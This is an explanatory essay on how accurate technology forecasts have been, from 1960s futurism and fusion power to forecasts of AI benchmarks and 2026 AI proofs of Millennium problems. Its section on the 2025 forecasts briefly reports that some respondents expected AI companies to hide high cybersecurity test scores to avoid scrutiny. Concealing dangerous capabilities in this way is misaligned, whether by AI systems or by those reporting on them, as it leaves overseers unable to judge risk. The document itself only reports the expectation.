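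Four forecasts drawn at random would be much better evidence. The chance that all four were wrong would be about 96% if experts were wrong 99% of the time, but only one in 100 million if they were right 99% of the time.

The famous failures prove that a confident expert can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often this happens. To measure that, someone has to score every forecast in a set, including the ones that came true.

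### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate every item on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method, in which ratings ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?", and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. About 45% of the items met that standard.

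The four best-rated items included television broadcast from satellites directly to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The four worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

It is hard to judge whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each item was. It is clearer that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds from five to one against to five to one on, or chances of 17% to 83%, so Muehlhauser points out that each of the first hundred must have seemed more than 83% likely to them. A planner who accepted their stated confidence would have prepared for nearly twice as many innovations as arrived, though the list could still have been useful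 to someone who expected about half of it to come true.

### Scoring the date

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 forecasts from many sources. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted event happened and its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

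A 2012 follow-up checked 1,055 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess. Muehlhauser finds these comparisons unconvincing because it is unclear what a random guess would be when a forecaster could have named any event and any year.

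He commissioned another study from the same group for his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology and other subjects, such as population and the economy. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. One of the reports was *The Year 2000*. Mullins checked 32 of its forecasts and found that 12 had succeeded, a slightly lower share than Albright's judges had found for the list of 100.

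### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much higher average score, 0.76, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements, giving partial credit to those that were half right.

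Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, at least as a tested system, even if it had arrived long before. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have robotic scout vehicles by 2020, and the first one worked in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as correct, but Fye and colleagues also judged timing and would have required the vehicle to arrive between 2013 and 2027. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 76% and 14%.

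They also applied a more generous test and found that for 89% of the statements, researchers had made significant progress and were still actively working on the technology. A technology can pass this test for decades without ever working, though the result may reassure someone choosing research to fund.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that they did not count technologies that arrived without appearing in any of the forecasts. The other studies have the same gap. A forecaster can therefore get a perfect score while missing the most important breakthrough of her time.

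### Three science-fiction writers

For his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky looked for people who had made many predictions but were not famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions. The table covers those that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left ambiguous predictions and near misses out of his percentages, and the last column gives the percentages with these counted as misses.

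| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate if those count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, based on how far it departed from what people expected at the time. On the hardest ones, Asimov was right on 10 of 21 and Clarke on 14 of 24, but Heinlein on only 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

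Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre but far from clueless. Other graders have been much harsher on futurists. Under one strict scoring, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, was right 7% of the time, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. In more lenient assessments cited by Karnofsky, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right or nearly right about as often as they were wrong, but his predictions for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right.

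The graders disagree partly because they scored different predictions and partly because they treated doubtful cases differently. A lenient grader credits a prediction that was "weakly true", which a strict one would count as a miss. Arb credited some statements that something "may well" happen, which a strict grader would refuse to score because no outcome could have proved them wrong. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

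Arb was also sometimes too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. Arb marked the prediction as incorrect, as a reader noted in a comment on Karnofsky's essay.

Lenient scores are reasonable evidence that thoughtful people can sometimes predict technology decades ahead, but strict scores are more useful to someone who has to act on a prediction exactly as written.

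Scoring old predictions by hand is slow. Arb's project took about eight weeks of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to score predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both identified, and it was generally harsher. The test was very small and used models that are now old, but a quicker way of scoring would let researchers check thousands of predictions by people whose forecasts nobody has thought worth scoring by hand.

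### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from the record of long-range forecasts but mostly failed. He had found several of the studies above but thought they all had serious flaws.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1972 was precise enough, predicting that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But a forecast from 1964 predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" without specifying how accurate they had to be.

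Even after Mullins left out forecasts that were too vague to use, about 41% of those she checked needed a moderate amount of interpretation or more. One forecast from 1964 was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. American soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942, so the forecasters presumably meant something else, but nobody can now tell what.

Other forecasts are precise, but the data needed to check them is missing. To judge a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, Mullins's team had to estimate from figures for other years.

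Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so a score of 50% could mean that they were well calibrated or that they were badly overconfident.

Even a high score means little without a baseline, because a forecaster can raise her score by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the same time, or with a straight line drawn through past data, but he rarely found either. He also found little sign that the forecasters had expected anyone to check their forecasts. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range forecasting projects ever went back to score the results.

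### Field, method and horizon

The hit rates therefore depend heavily on who scores the forecasts and how. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the same people applied the same rule throughout.

Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than others. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest.

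Part of the gap in the military study may come from contradictory statements in its list. The list included both the statement that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft and the statement that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. At most one of these could be right. The list had a similar pair about electromagnetic guns, and both pairs belonged to the group with the lowest score.

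Albright attributes the success of the computer forecasts to a steady trend. By 1967, computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for some time, and they continued to. This fits the evidence on cost curves and suggests that forecasters were good at extending a trend rather than at foreseeing breakthroughs.

The evidence on which forecasting methods work best is weaker than it looks. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. In Mullins's study, 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND. A NASA report accounted for half the successful forecasts based on numerical trends, and excluding it lowers their success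 rate to about 37%. The difference in success rates may therefore be due more to those two reports than to the methods.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether accuracy depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years. Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast can be three years off in either direction and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast can be nine years off. A constant success rate therefore means that the typical error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast, so even Mullins's figures do not show that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

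Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This finding only covers events that have happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. Any event that is now overdue was predicted too early, so forecasts as a whole probably lean towards optimism. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on impressions from wide reading rather than a count, suggests that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge this better but expect it too soon.

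### Fusion power

Fusion power is the best-known overdue breakthrough. Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Physicists in the 1950s had an encouraging precedent in nuclear fission, which was first used in a bomb in 1945 and was supplying a grid from a power station by 1954. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952, so the same nine-year gap would have put the first fusion power station in 1961.

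In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner. The rule that Fye and colleagues used would allow any date from 1969 to 1981. But the date when this prediction came true depends on what "release" means:

- In 1958 an experiment at Los Alamos in the United States produced a tiny amount of controlled fusion.
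- In 1991 the JET machine in England produced more than a million watts of fusion power for about two seconds, while using far more than that to heat the fuel.
- In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules from a pellet of fuel after its lasers had delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.
- If Bhabha meant a power station, it has not happened yet.

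All four answers are misses, and the first is a miss because it came too early.

Clarke was more cautious but still too hopeful. In 1960 he wrote that one could imagine, "perhaps before the end of this century", huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea. Karnofsky lists this as an incorrect prediction, although Clarke hedged it with "one can imagine" and "perhaps".

The main technical obstacle was heating the fuel to temperatures above that of the Sun's centre and keeping it contained. Most designs hold it in place with magnetic fields, but the hot gas kept escaping in ways the early researchers had not expected. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, though, the usual measure of performance, which combines the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it keeps its heat, rose about 10,000-fold. Someone extending that curve in 1997 would have expected a working reactor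 soon. But improvement depended on building ever larger machines, and the next one, an international project in France called ITER, has taken decades. Its builders once planned to switch it on in 2016, and in 2024 they postponed its main fusion experiments until 2039.

Money was the other obstacle. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency drew up a plan with several levels of spending. At the highest level, a demonstration power plant would run in about 1990, and at the lowest, perhaps never. Congress chose to spend little, so the 1990 forecast was never properly tested. Many forecasts depend on conditions like this, and scorers have to decide how to treat them. Kott and Perconti removed the conditions before scoring, and by that method the 1990 forecast would count as wrong.

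People joke that fusion is always a few decades away. Repeating that forecast may be reasonable, because if the yearly chance of success stays constant, the expected wait never gets shorter. But the long delay is evidence that the yearly chance was lower than Bhabha thought. With a constant yearly chance and even odds of a power station within 20 years, the probability of still having none after 71 years would be 0.5^(71/20), or about 9%. With even odds within 80 years, it would be about 54%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely in 1955 should now give the slower one a probability of about 86%. This calculation assumes constant effort, but private investors have put billions of dollars into fusion since 2020.

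## Forecasts of AI milestones compared with results

Recent forecasts about AI are much easier to score than Bhabha's prediction about fusion, because the people who collected them usually asked for probabilities or medians and specified in advance what would count as an answer. Some questions were about breakthroughs, including a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### The 2022 tournament

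The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a proven record in earlier tournaments) or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

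Four of those answers were AI results that most participants had thought unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
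| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems over two days. In July 2025, AI systems solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal.

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. But the outcomes had a common cause, because language models improved faster than participants expected, so the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

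By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

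The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their errors were smaller for AI but larger for climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either. The institute points out that many questions favoured these simple methods because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change would have scored well on average but would not have anticipated the olympiad gold.

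### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI, on how things would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
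| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

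The starting values for the first three tests include scores from o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, after some people had already answered. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts for the tests mostly right. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for the rest. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

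The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Some respondents reasoned only that the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, also overestimated it, forecasting a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

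The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the true total at the end of that year, about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion.

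Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even so, the group underestimated how much customers would pay for AI within a year and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill with much confidence.

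This survey's forecasts were much closer to the actual test scores than the 2022 tournament's were. One likely reason is that respondents were forecasting only a year ahead. They also had two years of experience with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. Enthusiasm for AI seems a less likely explanation, since respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner.

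### Early results for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and stopped taking answers on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's questions run to the end of the year. In mid-August, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, scored ten forecasts of her own in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

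In each of five areas, Cotra had chosen one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. By August, AI systems had got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might. AI had probably also made a passable visual novel, a simple game told in text and pictures. She was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and thought it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

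Her harder mathematics task for AI was to write a paper good enough for a top journal. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in the preceding months. Several people told her that the agents still explained their work too poorly to write such a paper alone, but she considered the forecast essentially beaten.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may turn out to be more accurate than that suggests. If they were right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of the year. By August, on a lenient count, it had completed three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Most of the surprises were in mathematics.

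*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the best model completes 80% of the time. Panellists forecast this measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

METR's figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the rise the experts expected by December had happened within three weeks.

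### Waiting for a Millennium problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

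Panellists who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The problem was later reported to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns fluid flow. Among the doubters, one expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Others pointed out that students can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques.

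On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal AI system produced the proof. Hassabis was therefore right about the problem and only a couple of months off on the date, although the proof came from a rival company.

The panel's question will still take years to settle, because a solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, noticed this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He will almost certainly be right under the rules, although AI has already solved the problem in the ordinary sense.

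He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, largely because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. Under the two-year rule, the panel's 20% for 2030 was in effect a forecast of a solution by about the end of 2028. OpenAI's proof came more than two years before that.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, AI helped solve a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, making up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million.

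Near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln x is prime. Adding up this density gives an estimate of the number of primes below x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is, in effect, the claim that the estimate is never far off.

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the error to a function now called the zeta function:

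ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values of s. Each point where the function equals zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the real part of that point is β, the wave grows roughly like x^β.

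Riemann conjectured that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some whose positions are easy to find. If he is right, the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of x, which is about as small as it could be.

### The partial result and the proof

Mathematicians had long known that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real parts below 1, but could not rule out real parts that came closer and closer to 1 as the imaginary part grew. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the real parts stay at least a fixed distance below 1, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. If the real parts were at most 0.9, for example, the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰ would be at most around 10⁹⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce that to around 10⁵⁰.

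The proof was one of 372 groups of results that OpenAI released that day, after giving a single model about 4,000 problems. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had thought that slightly widening the known zero-free region would be a massive breakthrough, and wrote that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the new result (Mowshowitz, 2026). Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see it in his lifetime.

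The full proof came 45 days later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it to a wider family of functions. He published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

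Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the code, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what the proof was. In a letter quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. He says he guided Claude to the right setting, and Claude then far outpaced him.

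On the same day, mathematicians learned of a draft proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, though Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If the draft is correct, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be another multiple discovery, and forecasters will have underestimated human mathematicians as well as AI.

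### What forecasters had expected

Forecasters found it harder to predict when the Riemann Hypothesis would be settled than whether it was true. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 63 people answered the question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* and together gave a 92% chance that it would be, if someone settles the matter by 2100.

In November 2025, the median forecast among 21 people on Metaculus was that a solution would come in December 2059. The site's forecast had moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and to 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz cautions that the last figure may not be fully up to date, since many people on the site rarely revise their answers. Even so, the median moved by about a quarter of a century in a year and was still nine years too late.

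Superforecasters also failed to predict it. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The word "another" suggests they already knew about Navier–Stokes.

A Claude model was more doubtful, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At a constant rate, its forecast implies an average wait of about 220 years, while the Metaculus median of 2035 corresponds to about 0.9% every 40 days, which is above the model's 0.5% limit. Claude later said its largest error was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

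The forecasting system was not simply weak. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as Claude are only about six months behind. But ordinary questions may be a poor test of how well a forecaster predicts breakthroughs.

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, made two statements that people have since quoted against him. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview published as *Terence Tao*, that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between separate areas. He gave no date, and the remark may prove correct. Alpöge says he and Claude began by combining two quite different ideas, and Keating's first impression was that the proof used completely different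 ingredients from OpenAI's partial result.

Tao made the other statement in mid-October, after that partial result, and reporters disagree about what he said. The Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he thought humans and AI might manage a proof "by 2050". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports him saying that nobody could expect one before 2050. Mowshowitz reproduces a version with the words "maybe 2050". A proof in 2026 is consistent with the first version but contradicts the second. All three suggest that Tao did not expect a proof within weeks.

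The small number of people working on the problem may have influenced forecasters. Shortly before AI sped up progress, Scientific American ran an article titled *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Slow progress by a handful of specialists was a poor guide to what would happen once AI companies applied large amounts of computing power.

After the proof, the price on a prediction market implied a more than 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

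### The people who were right

On 21 December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200, 41 days before the deadline. OpenAI had announced o3 and its large improvement on FrontierMath the day before the bet, so Schwartz may have been responding to real evidence.

But a bet at even odds makes financial sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 50%, and one jump on a test was weak evidence for that. Schwartz could probably also have got much longer odds from someone else. Mowshowitz similarly notes that Litt could easily have hedged by betting the other way elsewhere. Schwartz was right to take the possibility seriously, but his win owed a good deal to luck.

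A writer called Myk came even closer, but by chance. In a joke post on 20 July 2026, he imagined the hypothesis being proved on 21 November, the day the checkers confirmed the real proof. The imagined proof fits in a tweet, and in the same post someone overturns Gödel's theorems the following February.

A single correct prediction about AI doesn't show whether its author has any skill, because many people post predictions and others look for the ones that match after a surprise. Suppose 200 people each predict a different event, and each event has an independent 2% chance of happening. On average, four of them will be right, and the chance that at least one is right is 98%.

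Hassabis showed more evidence of skill, because he named a short period and knew what his own researchers were doing. He also had a commercial reason to sound confident, so people outside the company could reasonably have discounted what he said. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that experts cannot tell how close a breakthrough is, succeeded with a forecast that gave no date. The day after Schwartz's bet, he told his readers that, unless they died first, they would predictably hear one day that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and might as well feel the shock now.

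One very small market also did fairly well. By February 2026, 16 traders had bet play money on the Manifold market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* The price implied a 20% chance of a proof by humans and AI together, 3% for AI alone and 75% for no proof. The rules also required publication in a journal, so the traders may have thought a proof was more likely than these figures suggest. With so few traders, the price could have reflected the opinion of one or two people.

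### Measured curves and single events

Forecasters were most accurate about test scores a year ahead and least accurate about the olympiad gold and the Riemann proof. This suggests that they can predict the trend in a measured quantity fairly well but not a single event, although there are enough exceptions to need explaining.

Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated scores on three tests, all of which had scores that had been measured over time. Forecasts for AI revenue were also too low, while those for carbon capture were at least 32 times too high. The forecasts for METR's task length may still turn out right, although by early May it had already risen most of the way to the level expected by December. Forecasting only a year ahead seems to help, but it didn't prevent the error in the revenue forecast.

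Test scores also look easier to forecast than they are because they cannot exceed 100%. On Cybench, the forecast of 62% was only 20 percentage points below the result of 82%, but it implied that AI would fail 38% of the tasks, more than twice the actual 18%. Revenue has no such ceiling to limit the error from a wrong growth forecast.

Some forecasts of single events were good. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that this would happen by July 2025, and AI had solved none by then. But a forecast of "not yet" is correct every year until the milestone is reached, so a long run of such successes is little evidence that a forecaster would recognize the year when "not yet" is wrong.

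Whether a result seems badly forecast also depends on the form of the question. If AI Digest had asked whether a model would pass 80% on Cybench, most respondents would presumably have said no, and been wrong. Olympiad performance can likewise be tracked as a score over time. Google DeepMind's system scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one point short of gold. The best systems scored 35 in 2025 and the full 42 in 2026. Anyone forecasting in the autumn of 2024 had a score to extrapolate from, which participants in the 2022 tournament did not.

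The Riemann hypothesis had no comparable score. The nearest thing to a measurement was the partial result of 6 October, and nobody could tell from it whether closing the remaining gap would take six weeks or several decades.

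## What this implies for forecasts of advanced AI

Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. As with the Riemann hypothesis, there is no agreed measure of progress that a forecaster could extrapolate to a date of success. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* discusses a survey of 352 AI researchers, whose combined estimate was that it would take 121 years to reach a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation. A random subset, asked instead when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, answered 44 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should have been close.

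People draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty of forecasting breakthroughs. Some want preparations to begin now, because nobody can rule out that advanced AI is near. Others think claims that it is near are unfounded, because nobody knows how to make the breakthroughs it needs. Forecasters who rely on trends think they can avoid much of the problem by measuring the inputs to AI development.

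### Preparing without a warning

The lesson Yudkowsky and Toby Ord draw from the Wright and Fermi episodes also applies to confident claims that advanced AI is far off. Yudkowsky adds that people who plan to wait for a clear sign of advanced AI will not get one.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no equivalent for AI, because when a machine does something impressive, people can always argue that the task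 needed less intelligence than they had thought.

The reaction to the Riemann proof fits this prediction. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote afterwards that people had long named this result as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

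The evidence was arguable, as Yudkowsky expected, but it led several of the best-informed companies to ask for a slowdown without waiting for agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

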